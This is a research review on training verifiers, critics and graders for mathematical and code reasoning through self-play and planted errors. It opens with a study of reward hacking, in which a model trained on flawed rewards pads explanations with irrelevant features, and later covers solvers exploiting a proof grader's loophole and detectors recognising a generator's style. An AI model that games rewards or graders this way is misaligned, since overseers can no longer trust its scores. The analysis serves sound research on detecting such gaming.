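Reward hacking is hard to study because researchers usually lack a perfect measure of reasoning to compare with the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the right reasons exactly. The task is to explain decisions by access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and authorisation level. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees a given decision.

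Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for 150 steps to explain a decision by citing features. The exact reward is an F1 score that combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation includes. Explanations lose points for excessive length or the wrong decision. In the control runs, they trained the model with this reward, and in the other runs they used several flawed versions of it. They computed the exact score throughout every run.

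The table gives exact scores on 96 test cases from policies that were not in the training data. The model started at 0.731. Where two scores appear, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Share of the necessary features cited | 0.692 |
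| Whether the stated decision is correct | 0.714 |
| Exact reward, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact reward, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact reward for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact reward, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.865 |

The second and third rewards do not penalise citing irrelevant features, and the model learned to exploit this by citing more of them. Suppose two features determine a decision and an explanation cites those two along with six others. The second reward is at its maximum because the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision, but the exact F1 score is 0.4 before any deductions because only a quarter of the cited features matter. In the first run with this reward, the flawed score reached 0.940 on the test cases while the exact score fell to 0.667.

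Rewarding only the decision failed differently. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so every explanation in a group usually received the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Some inaccurate rewards did no clear harm. Removing a rule from the policy produced many wrong scores but rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher, and this kind of training depends mostly on the ranking. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each reward's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then fitted the loss in exact score, compared with the control runs, to

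$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

$s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the model learned anything. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic rewards, which score explanations too highly on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic reward can reinforce a learnable bad habit, whereas a pessimistic reward mostly fails to reinforce good behaviour.

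Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training settings, and found smaller effects in the same direction. The reward for sufficient features lowered the exact score in all ten runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The task also differs greatly from mathematics, because the model picks features from a fixed list and doesn't build one step on another.

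If the same asymmetry holds for mathematical reasoning, a detector that misses errors is a riskier training reward than one that raises false alarms. SPC's critic began to miss more errors in long reasoning during self-play. Chen and colleagues did not use it to train a solver, so it is unknown whether a solver would learn to exploit those misses. A suitable test would track the critic's score during training and have people judge a sample of the solver's steps. If the score rose while step accuracy fell, that would show the solver was exploiting the critic, even if its final answers were still correct.

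## Detectors that learn the generator's habits

A detector can also exploit its reward, because it earns +1 for flagging a planted error whether it found the mistake or only recognised the generator's writing. It can also do well because the generator makes only a few kinds of error, or because the two models share misconceptions that never come up in the game. The win rate doesn't distinguish these cases from skill at checking reasoning.

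### Traces of editing

In SPC's game, the generator writes every wrong step and a solver writes every right one. In APRM's game, the right steps come from the reference solutions in MATH and the wrong ones come from a Llama model. A detector could therefore win every time in either game by identifying the source of the step. In use, a solver writes all the steps, so a detector that relied only on the source would accept every step. Its recall would be 100% on right steps and 0% on wrong ones, an average of 50%.

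The clues can be slight, such as a solver putting each sum on its own line while the generator writes one long sentence. Of the three planted errors that Juneja and colleagues print for the die problem, two start by announcing a task ("We first determine", "We must find"), while the gold step beside them starts with the faces of the die. Three examples are weak evidence about the whole set, but a detector could easily learn to recognise a habit like this.

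Errors in code also differ by source. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, collected faulty programs for the same tasks from four sources, two involving people and two using only language models. They turned the difference between each faulty program and a correct one into a vector, and found that a bug's nearest neighbours tended to come from the same source. Some of this clustering is probably due to the size of the change, because annotators made one to four small edits to a correct program, while the models wrote whole programs.

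APRM's limits on length and editing should remove the most obvious traces, but they apply to each step separately. If most planted steps were 10% longer than the gold ones, each would pass the filter and the detector could still use length as a clue. Self-play also discourages traces, because the generator loses reward when the detector recognises its style, so training pushes it to write more like the solver. SPC's two rounds left little time for this to happen.

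One way to look for traces is to show a detector only the step, without the problem or the earlier working. "A 25% rise then adds £20" is wrong in the jacket problem but would be right for a price of £80, so nobody can judge it alone. A detector that reliably rejects such steps must be using the wording. Some errors, such as "25% of £60 is £12", are visible on their own, so the detector's score on planted errors needs to be compared with its score on natural ones. If it scored 85% on planted errors and 60% on natural ones, traces would be a likely reason, unless more of the planted errors were visible on their own.

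Another test is to have one model reword every step, right or wrong, so that all of them have the same style. If the detector then catches fewer planted errors, it was probably relying on the original wording. The labels need to be checked again after rewording, because a model asked to restate "25% of £60 is £12" may correct it to £15. Natural errors should be reworded too, to check whether rewording makes any error harder to judge.

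Chen and colleagues report neither test, and Juneja and colleagues describe neither among their experiments. SPC's PRM800K test does provide some indirect evidence. The same solver wrote the right and the wrong step in each pair, so traces of the generator can't explain the rise from 71.0% to 75.8%.

Traces could still have inflated the results within the game. Critic 1 caught 86.8% of generator 1's errors, 19 points more than critic 0. On PRM800K, its error recall was only 12 points higher than critic 0's, and it also flagged more correct steps as errors. On DeltaBench, its error recall was 15 points lower than critic 0's. A critic that had learned the generator's habits would produce this pattern. But generator 1 had trained to fool critic 0, which left more room for improvement on generator 1's errors than on natural ones.

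### A narrow range of errors

A generator repeats the kinds of error that earn a reward. Suppose the detector often misses percentages taken of the wrong quantity. The generator can then plant this error in problems about wages, populations and interest until the detector learns to catch it. But the detector may still accept "$x^2 = 9$, so $x = 3$", which loses the solution $-3$, because the generator never produced an error of that kind.

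SPC's generator names one of its five error types before it writes each step, so counting the types after each round would have been an easy way to check whether the range of errors was shrinking. Chen and colleagues don't report these counts or how often the critic caught each type. The counts would still miss narrowing within a type, for example if all the generator's "calculation errors" were dropped minus signs.

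A stronger test uses a *held-out generator*, a model from another family that took no part in training. Its errors may be easier or harder to catch than the training generator's, so the useful measure is the improvement over a detector trained without self-play. If self-play raised the catch rate by 15 points on the training generator's errors but only 3 points on the held-out generator's, most of the improvement would be specific to the training generator.

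Neither team reports this test. Chen and colleagues measured all three of their generators against critic 0, but all come from the same Qwen model. Juneja and colleagues tried a larger generator, but it was another Llama model and they used it for training.

Restricting the range of errors worked badly in the software experiments. Choi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to plant bugs in working programs and to repair them. They tested its repairs on 127 new tasks, using one bug from each of the four sources per task. When the model could plant bugs by changing a program in any way, training raised its average fix rate from 25.8% to 29.1%. When it had to choose from a set of mutations to the program's syntax, the average was 23.4%, slightly below the untrained model's.

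The restricted version did worst on bugs that two language models, one of them its own starting model, had made while trying to solve the task. It repaired about 3.5% of them, while the untrained model repaired 7%. The difference is only about nine programs out of 254, but there is no sign that practice on the fixed mutations helped with natural errors.

### Errors that drift away from real ones

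A generator that can make any change may introduce errors that no one would make. Tests can't detect this, because they only show whether the program is broken. The label checks in SPC and APRM have the same limitation.

Choi and colleagues call a bug valid if the program runs and fails at least one test. The model tries to repair each valid bug four times. The bug earns +1 if one to three attempts succeed, and −0.2 if all or none do. An invalid bug earns −1. The reward does not take into account how realistic a bug is.

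The generator's bugs became harder for a frozen copy of the repairing model to fix, and the repairing model got better at fixing bugs from a frozen generator. But its fix rate on bugs from the four outside sources rose early in training and later fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited.

Their remedy, *Anchored Self-Play*, uses a pool of 900 reference bugs, divided equally among the four sources and taken from training tasks. Reference bugs replace some of the generated ones when the model practises repairs. The generator also earns a bonus for changes that resemble those in the pool:

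$$r = r_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\bigl(s(b) - \bar{s}\bigr)$$

Here $s(b)$ is the average similarity between the change that created bug $b$ and the five most similar reference changes, and $\bar{s}$ is a running average of the generator's recent scores. The generator therefore earns the bonus only for bugs that are more like the references than its usual output. The clip and the small weight $\lambda$ keep the bonus from outweighing the main reward.

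| Training | Qwen-7B's errors (%) | gpt-oss-20b's errors (%) | Human bugs (%) | Human-edited model bugs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Repairs only, with reference bugs | 10.2 | 12.6 | 58.3 | 30.7 | 27.9 |
| Self-play | 8.7 | 12.6 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 |
| Anchored, human references only | 11.8 | 11.0 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| Anchored, model references only | 13.4 | 17.3 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 34.4 |
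| Anchored, all four sources | 21.3 | 21.3 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 36.1 |

(The published averages for the two single-type pools appear to have changed places. The table follows the individual scores.)

Anchoring raised the average fix rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play, more than twice the standard error of the difference. Most of the gain came from the two sets of natural errors. On human bugs, the gain was 1.3 points, or fewer than two programs. These bugs are also planted errors, because annotators inserted them on request.

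Each part of the method did little on its own. Mixing in reference bugs alone averaged 29.5%, and the similarity bonus alone averaged 30.9%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the bonus keeps the generated bugs realistic while the mixing lets the repairing model keep practising on real ones. The size of the interaction is uncertain because the gains are small and each version has only one score.

The abstract describes self-play as getting worse on human-written bugs. The decline is from its own earlier peak, and its score in the main results, 63.7%, is still above the untrained model's 58.3%. In a separate comparison, self-play scored 31.7% on human bugs, and 28.5% when the generator and the repairing model had separate weights. Choi and colleagues don't explain why these scores are so much lower than in the main results. One possible explanation is that they were measured later in training.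 If so, the drift eventually hurt performance badly, and it did not depend on one model playing both roles.

Anchoring works best when the references resemble the test. With only human references, the fix rate on gpt-oss-20b's errors was 11.0%, no better than ordinary self-play. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 faulty programs, the anchored model scored 60.3% and ordinary self-play 58.7%, a difference close to what chance would produce. Anchored training directly on part of DebugBench gave 66.3% on the rest.

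Similarity between vectors is also a rough measure of realism. In one anchored bug, a function that should return the names of saved files instead returns the word "error", a mistake few programmers would make.

All these scores measure repair, where the model is told that the program is broken and is given the failed tests, whereas a detector has to decide whether anything is wrong. The result is still a warning for SPC and APRM, because it shows that self-play can look successful by the game's own measures while performance on errors from outside the game falls.

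SPC already has a weak anchor to natural errors, because its generator first imitated those in PRM800K and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that starting point. APRM's filters keep a planted error close to a correct step rather than to natural errors, which its generator never sees. Either system could mix labelled natural errors into every round. This would bring back some of the human labelling that self-play is meant to avoid, but perhaps not much, since Anchored Self-Play improved with as few as 50 references.

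### Blind spots that both models share

In both systems, the generator and the detector start from the same base model. Suppose this model treats 1 as a prime number. Given the correct step "the primes below 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7", the generator might add 9 or leave out 7. It would not add 1 to create an error, because it treats 1 as a correct entry. The detector would accept a solver's list that began with 1, and nothing in the game would train it to reject that list.

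The reward could in principle expose the misconception. If the generator added 1 by accident and the label check marked the step wrong, the generator would get a reward of +1 and learn to repeat the error. But SPC's generator plans each error before writing it, and it can't deliberately plan a mistake it doesn't recognise as one. SPC's choice of problems makes such accidents even rarer, because when a misconception causes a solver to fail a problem in all four attempts, SPC drops the problem for that solver.

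Similarity between the generator and the detector can also help. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a prover very similar to its verifier can anticipate the verifier's mistakes, which should help a generator find errors that are hard to detect. But this only helps it find weaknesses it can predict.

A held-out generator from a different model family would test for shared blind spots as well as for a narrow range. ProcessBench could also help, because it contains natural errors by both Qwen and Llama models. Chen and colleagues could have used it to check whether their Qwen-based critic missed more of the Qwen models' errors, but they report scores only by source of problem. APRM's detector improved the work of solvers from OpenAI and Google, so it is useful outside its own family, but Juneja and colleagues used no Llama solver for comparison.

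### Grading proofs from the same family

The most direct evidence comes from models that neither team trained. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had three models each write proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The same three models then marked them, with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. The table gives each grader's average distance from the experts' marks, with its average bias in brackets. A positive bias means the grader was too generous.

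| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.12 (−0.37) | 0.78 (+0.31) | 0.99 (−0.07) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.23 (−0.09) | 1.62 (+1.42) | 1.18 (+0.45) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.18 (+0.23) | 1.43 (+0.96) | 1.50 (+0.99) |

Every grader was least accurate on its own model's proofs, with an average error of 1.41 marks, compared with 1.13 on other models' proofs. Each grader and each author has equal weight in both averages, so the difference can't come merely from one poor grader or one author whose proofs are hard to mark. The difference is modest, though, and is based on 145 proofs for each pairing of grader and author.

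Shared blind spots would make a grader too generous to its own proofs. Gemini and R1 were too generous to theirs, but o3 was too harsh on its own. It still graded them more accurately than the other two did. Ma and colleagues built their final grader, ProofGrader, from five runs of o3, so ProofGrader's higher error on o3's proofs may come from being too strict, which is a less dangerous fault in a detector than leniency.

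The table also shows that different families make some of the same mistakes. All three graders gave Gemini's proofs too many marks, and R1 overmarked them almost as much as its own. A detector from another family might therefore miss many of the errors that the solver's own family misses. The marking schemes could contribute to the overmarking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, although experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality.

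These graders had far more help than SPC's critic or APRM's detector. Without the reference solutions and marking schemes, o3's average bias across all proofs rose from −0.01 to +0.92 marks, and R1's from +0.73 to +2.58. Ma and colleagues don't break those biases down by which model wrote the proof, so it is unclear whether graders become even more generous to proofs from their own model family without this help.

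### Flawed proofs that a grader accepts

In some systems for solving competition problems, a solver writes a proof, a grader criticises it, and the solver revises it until the grader accepts it. The solver and grader are usually copies of the same model. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process can end in a wrong proof that both accept.

Their main example is a system by Huang and Yang. According to Luong and colleagues, on 28 of 30 hard problems it produced a proof that received five perfect marks in a row from its own grader, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. The details suggest causes other than a shared blind spot, although the result looks like one on a large scale.

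Dang and colleagues examined a single run of the system. It finished 15 of the 30 problems, and an automatic grader with access to reference solutions gave full marks to 14 of the proofs and no marks to one. The failed proof established two partial results and included a statement that the last step was missing. The system's own grader checked only whether the partial results were true. It accepted the proof in six of 20 further checks, but never accepted it once Dang and colleagues had removed the statement. So the solver had found a loophole in how the grader handled its task, and the grader's mistake can be explained without a mathematical misconception shared by both.

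Repeated attempts make any such loophole more damaging. If a grader accepts a flawed proof 30% of the time, the chance of five acceptances in a row is $0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$. The full system can run up to 100 times in parallel and stop when a proof passes. If every run produced such a proof, at least one would pass about 22% of the time. Much of the gap between one run and the full system may come from this kind of selection.

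A grader can also be misled by reading the solver's earlier attempts. To test this, Dang and colleagues took 73 claims that had come up during attempted proofs and had a model try to prove or disprove each one. The model settled 30 claims when it saw only the claim, but 25 when it also saw the original problem and two earlier attempts. They stress that it failed to settle 20 of the 30 once the extra text was added, but it also settled 15 of the other 43 only with that text. A difference of 20 to 15 could easily be chance. They also had no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

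None of the reported runs used a grader from a different model family than the solver, so the results don't show how much harm comes from using the same model to write and grade the proofs.

### How far the remedies go

SPC takes its solutions from three solvers in two model families, so the critic reads more varied working, but the same Qwen generator writes all the planted errors. This variety may even make the edits easier to spot, because a step written by Qwen probably stands out more in a Llama model's solution. Comparing the critic's catch rates across solvers would test this.

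APRM's pool of past generators helps prevent forgetting, but they are all versions of one model and share many of the same habits. If the starting model consistently failed to detect a type of mistake, the versions trained from it are unlikely to plant it.

The entropy bonus is meant to keep the generator's output varied, but it measures variety in wording. A generator that plants one miscalculation in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. One that plants ten equally likely kinds of error, each in a single wording, has an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. At APRM's weight of 0.01, the bonus is 0.069 for the first and 0.023 for the second, so the generator with the narrower range of errors gets the larger bonus.

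The proof against collapse has the same weakness, because it shows that every output has a non-zero probability but not how often each kind of error appears. When the penalty and the bonus have equal weights, errors that earn the same reward have probabilities at the optimum proportional to the square roots of their initial ones. If the initial model was a million times less likely to write one such error than another, the first is still a thousand times less likely at the optimum. The regularisation therefore preserves many of the initial model's gaps. Juneja and colleagues note that, as the penalty's weight approaches zero, the generator concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward.

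Adding detectors helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Five runs of o3 on the same proof have much in common, and taking their median lowered the average error only from 0.98 marks to 0.93 in the tests by Ma and colleagues. If two detectors each miss a share $w$ of errors and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$w^2 + \rho\,w(1-w)$$

For $w = 0.25$, this is 6% if the misses are independent and 16% if the correlation is 0.5. A second detector from another family is still useful when the correlation is 0.5, but much less than if the misses were independent.

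The most direct remedy would be to train the detector against generators from two or more model families and test it on another family. Each generator should also reword some correct steps without changing their meaning, so that the detector can't infer the label from the generator's style. SPC's rollout test can check the planted errors whichever model wrote them, and a reworded step could count as correct if the solver succeeds from it as often as from the original. Someone would still need to check a few hundred of the reworded steps by hand, because a solver can correct a mistake and still succeed.

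## Transfer from planted errors to natural errors and other subjects

A detector's test can differ from its training in five ways, listed here roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| Level of transfer | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| New problems | The problems, although the same models write the solutions and plant the errors |
| New solvers | A different model writes the solutions or plants the errors |
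| Natural errors | A solver made the errors while trying to be right |
| Harder mathematics | The problems need longer or more advanced reasoning |
| Other subjects | The reasoning is about code, physics or another field |

The order isn't strict, since a natural slip in a physics calculation may be easier to catch than a planted gap in an olympiad proof. Most tests also change several things at once, which makes failures hard to interpret. For example, SPC's critic lost error recall on DeltaBench, but the errors, the solvers and the length of the reasoning all differed from those in its training.

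### Planting errors in olympiad proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in proofs and trained graders on the altered proofs. Their method, TROJAN, starts from a reference proof and a marking scheme that divides seven points among the parts of the proof, then sets a target score for each part. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites the proof so that every part earns exactly its target.

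The size of the error has to match the points lost. If a part should lose one of its three points, the prompt suggests a small gap, such as an unchecked edge case. If it should lose all three, the prompt suggests a missing argument or a theorem used when its conditions don't hold. APRM's detector tends to miss this last kind of error.

One example uses a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to show that, for any positive integers $k$ and $d$, every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ is greater than $d$ when $n$ is odd and large enough. The reference proof uses $n^k < (2n)^k$ to show that the number has at most $k$ digits, then shows that each of them is greater than $d$. The altered proof covers the same digits but doesn't explain why there are no others, so it loses one point. SPC and APRM couldn't plant this error because their generators replace steps but never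 delete them.

Claude also checks the labels. With a different prompt, it grades its own altered proof and suggests changes, revising the proof until it has accepted the result twice in a row or used up five rounds. The target score then serves as the label. Claude is not trained to fool a grader, so these planted errors do not adapt to one, unlike those in SPC and APRM.

Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement between two sets of marks by quadratic weighted kappa:

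$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(m-e)^2\bigr]}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2 + (\bar m - \bar e)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the grader's mark and $e$ the expert's, with variances $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ and averages $\bar m$ and $\bar e$. The denominator is the expected squared difference if the grader's marks were shuffled among the proofs, so $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for marks unrelated to the proofs.

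Experts checked 50 of the altered proofs. Their marks agreed with the target scores at $\kappa = 0.78$, with 83% within one point and the other 17% off by two points or more. The revisions seem to matter a lot. In a trial with ten proofs per setting, $\kappa$ was 0.58 after a single round of criticism and 0.88 with the settings the team chose.

### Graders trained on those proofs

Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a training set containing altered proofs from four competitions. They tested the models on 48 proofs with human-planted errors, covering the six USAMO 2025 problems. The graders marked each proof with and without the reference solution and marking scheme.

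| Grader | Model that planted the training errors | USAMO 2025 in training | $\kappa$ with scheme | $\kappa$ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | None (untrained) | – | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 9 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 9 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 9 billion | DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 27 billion | None (untrained) | – | 0.36 | −0.11 |
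| 27 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 27 billion | DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0.40 | 0.06 |

About a third of the smaller grader's apparent progress came from training on the same six problems. Without them, $\kappa$ rose to 0.23 instead of 0.35. This version is the fairer test, and it tests transfer at the level of new solvers because people planted the test errors, while a model planted the training errors.

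The choice of injecting model made less difference than the published comparison suggests. In that comparison, Claude's training data scores 0.35 and DeepSeek's 0.23, and both sets are described as leaving out USAMO 2025. But Claude's figures are identical to those from the run that included USAMO 2025. When both sets leave out those problems, they tie at 0.23 if the grader has the marking scheme, and DeepSeek's data does better if the grader doesn't have it. No such run exists for the larger grader.

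All these figures are rough, because with 48 proofs a correlation of about this size has a standard error of around 0.14. Two human annotators agreed at 0.76 on the same proofs, so even the best trained grader in the table was far from expert level. Training also did little to improve grading without a marking scheme, which is how a detector normally has to work.

### The same graders on natural errors

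The test on natural errors used ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' collection of model-written proofs marked by experts. Ospanov and colleagues removed any overlap between it and their training data. In the table, the typical error is the root mean square difference from the experts' marks, and a positive bias means the grader's marks were too high on average.

| Grader | Marking scheme | $\kappa$ | Typical error | Bias |
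|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | Yes | 0.70 → 0.79 | 2.29 → 1.50 | +1.11 → +0.15 |
| 27 billion | Yes | 0.80 → 0.81 | 1.81 → 1.44 | +0.41 → −0.12 |
| 9 billion | No | 0.47 → 0.53 | 3.16 → 2.32 | +1.98 → +0.93 |
| 27 billion | No | 0.49 → 0.48 | 3.08 → 2.36 | +1.04 → +0.28 |

Training on planted errors also brought the marks closer to the experts' marks on natural errors. This is the most direct evidence that planted errors can help with natural ones in advanced mathematics. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that the planted errors generalise to real mistakes.

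The larger grader's results call for more caution. Its typical error fell by a fifth or more, but $\kappa$ hardly moved, apparently because the grader's marks also became less spread out. The published figures for grading without a marking scheme imply that the denominator in the formula for $\kappa$ fell from $3.08^2/0.51 \approx 18.6$ before training to $2.36^2/0.52 \approx 10.7$ afterwards. The experts' marks had not changed, and the smaller bias explains only about 1.0 of the drop, so the rest must come from the narrower spread of the grader's marks.

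A grader that gives fewer extreme marks makes smaller mistakes on average, even if it is no better at telling good proofs from bad. The implied denominator also fell in the other three cases, so some of the smaller grader's rise in $\kappa$ may have the same cause. A plain correlation with the experts' marks would help separate the two explanations, because spread and bias don't affect it.

The two tests also show that planted errors can be harder to catch than natural ones. Given a marking scheme, the untrained 9-billion-parameter grader scored 0.70 on ProofBench but only 0.02 on the USAMO proofs. The two sets differ in their problems and in the spread of their marks, but part of the gap probably arises because people planted the errors in correct proofs, so the altered proofs still follow the right outline and name the right theorems.

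A grader that compares a proof with the marking scheme line by line will find most of what the scheme lists. With the scheme, Kimi-K2.5, one of the other models tested, gave full marks in all 16 attempts to a proof that deserved none. Without it, the model averaged 0.69 out of 7 on that proof and listed six major flaws. Ospanov and colleagues found that weaker graders often awarded points for mentioning the expected theorem, while stronger ones traced the consequences of an early mistake through the rest of the proof.

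### When training on planted errors fails

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result from a simpler experiment in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small models to notice and correct mistakes in their own working on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku, where a program can check every step.

In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted between one and four wrong steps, following each with a fixed phrase admitting a mistake and then the correct step. For example, a solution might give 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, followed by the admission and the right sum, 96,252. Wu and colleagues trained the models to imitate the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so the models didn't practise making errors.

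In the test, a model continued solutions that had been cut off just after their first error. Some of these errors came from the same program, and others were natural errors by a second model that had the same starting point but had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised (%) | Natural errors recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
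| Gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

Even in the best case, recognising an error often didn't lead to a correction. The Qwen model corrected 99% of planted multiplication errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the wrong step. On multiplication, the training raised final accuracy by less than five points for every model. On Sudoku, it added about ten points for two of the three models and nothing for the third.

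Wu and colleagues had modelled the program's errors on real ones and checked how well they matched, which counts against the explanation that the program planted the wrong kinds of error. They took 100 natural multiplication errors by each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same point in the working. The exact natural error appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. For Qwen, the program gave the exact error a probability above 15% in 70 of the 100 cases.

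The planted errors still differed from natural ones in where they occurred. The program placed errors at random, including in additions that the model would have done correctly, whereas natural errors occur where the model assigns a fairly high probability to the wrong result.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to an easy addition a probability of 99%. If a program changes that answer, the model can flag the step just because the new answer is improbable. On a harder addition, the model might give the wrong answer a probability of 60% and write it for that reason. A model that had learned to flag improbable steps would catch the planted error but miss the natural one. The repeated mistakes fit this account, since Wu and colleagues take them as a sign that the model still gives the wrong step the highest probability.

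Adaptive planted errors may have an advantage over random ones. SPC's generator gets no reward for an error that its critic flags, so training pushes it towards errors plausible enough for the critic to miss. Because both models start from the same Qwen model, some of these may be errors that a Qwen solver would make naturally. Shared blind spots limit this benefit, though.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors. In these early attempts, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or produced errors that looked unnatural. SPC avoids part of this problem by showing its detector only the altered step, and TROJAN avoids part of it by revising each proof several times.

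### When it works, and on which errors

Li and colleagues report far better results with Guided Adversarial Self-Play, in which a "polluter" corrupts a solver's working. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on problems from MATH. The solver continues from the corrupted working and is rewarded only if it reaches the right answer.

At first it almost never does, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to reward. If a solver recovers with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success is

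$$1-(1-p)^G$$

Each group has 64 attempts, so with $p = 0.001$ only about 6% of groups would contain a success, and the solver would learn nothing from the rest. Li and colleagues therefore added *repair guidance*. The model writes a short correction using both the original and corrupted passages, then learns to produce that correction from the corrupted passage alone.

In the MR-GSM8K test of error detection, a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution and explain what is wrong with it. The table shows the share of cases in which it did both correctly.

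| Training | R1-Distill-1.5B (%) | DeepScaleR-1.5B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| Adaptive polluter, no repair guidance | 11.2 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 28.7 |
| Fixed polluter, own repairs | 13.0 | 14.6 | 22.4 | 33.0 |
| Adaptive polluter, GPT-5's repairs | 15.1 | 16.7 | 25.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5 as polluter, own repairs | 40.8 | 43.2 | 56.0 | 68.5 |
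| Adaptive polluter, own repairs | 43.7 | 46.8 | 59.3 | 72.7 |

The quality of the planted errors may matter more than whether the polluter adapts. With the same kind of repair guidance, the smallest model scored 43.7% when the polluter kept learning and 13.0% when it didn't. But it scored 40.8% when trained on errors from GPT-5, which was never trained against the solver either. The adaptive polluter was better than GPT-5 for all four models, though only by 3 to 4 points. Adapting seems to let a small model plant errors about as useful as those from a much stronger model.

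Training on GPT-5's repairs helped far less than training on the model's own. According to Li and colleagues, a model learns slowly from corrections it would be very unlikely to write itself.

The MR-GSM8K scores are harder to assign to a level of transfer, because Li and colleagues don't state whether a solver or a person made the benchmark's errors. Two of their other tests are clearer. One belongs to the level of new solvers, because GPT-5 corrupts the solver's working on grade-school problems. The other tests natural errors, because the solver sees its own wrong solution, is told that it is incorrect, and tries again.

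| Model | Right answers after GPT-5's corruption, before → after training (%) | Gain from revising its own wrong solution, before → after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.4 → 95.6 | 0.2 → 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 → 98.6 | 0.2 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 → 98.2 | 2.3 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 → 98.7 | 4.2 → 10.7 |

The trained models almost always recovered from planted errors but rarely corrected their own. Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems. The middle column includes only problems that the model normally solved in all four attempts, while the last column includes only problems it had just failed. Training also raised R1-Distill's ordinary accuracy from 58.7% to 70.3%, so the problems it still failed were probably harder.

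The polluter's instructions may explain some of the rest. If a passage contains numbers or mathematical facts, the polluter is told to plant the error by changing those, not by adding sentences. It might change $10 - 1 = 9$ to $10 - 1 = 8$. A solver that fails a word problem has often misread it or chosen the wrong method, and practice at spotting altered numbers would not help a detector much to detect those mistakes.

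The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since both found excellent results on planted errors and much weaker ones on natural errors. Wu and colleagues used imitation and errors from a fixed program, while Li and colleagues rewarded right answers and let the errors adapt. Adaptive errors and reinforcement learning gave more useful training overall, because ordinary accuracy rose as well. Neither study shows that a model trained on planted errors learns to correct its own mistakes nearly as well as it corrects planted ones.

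They also test something slightly different from what SPC and APRM need. A solver that revises its own work must both find and correct the error, while a separate detector only has to find it. The recognition rates of Wu and colleagues and the MR-GSM8K scores are therefore more relevant, but they support different conclusions. A detector also judges other models' work, so it may catch errors that the solver missed.

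### Bugs in computer programs

Several years before SPC, *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) applied a similar game to code. Its system, BugLab, trained a *selector* to plant bugs in Python programs and a detector to find and fix them. The models were much smaller than today's language models and worked on a graph of the program that linked, for example, the places that use the same variable.

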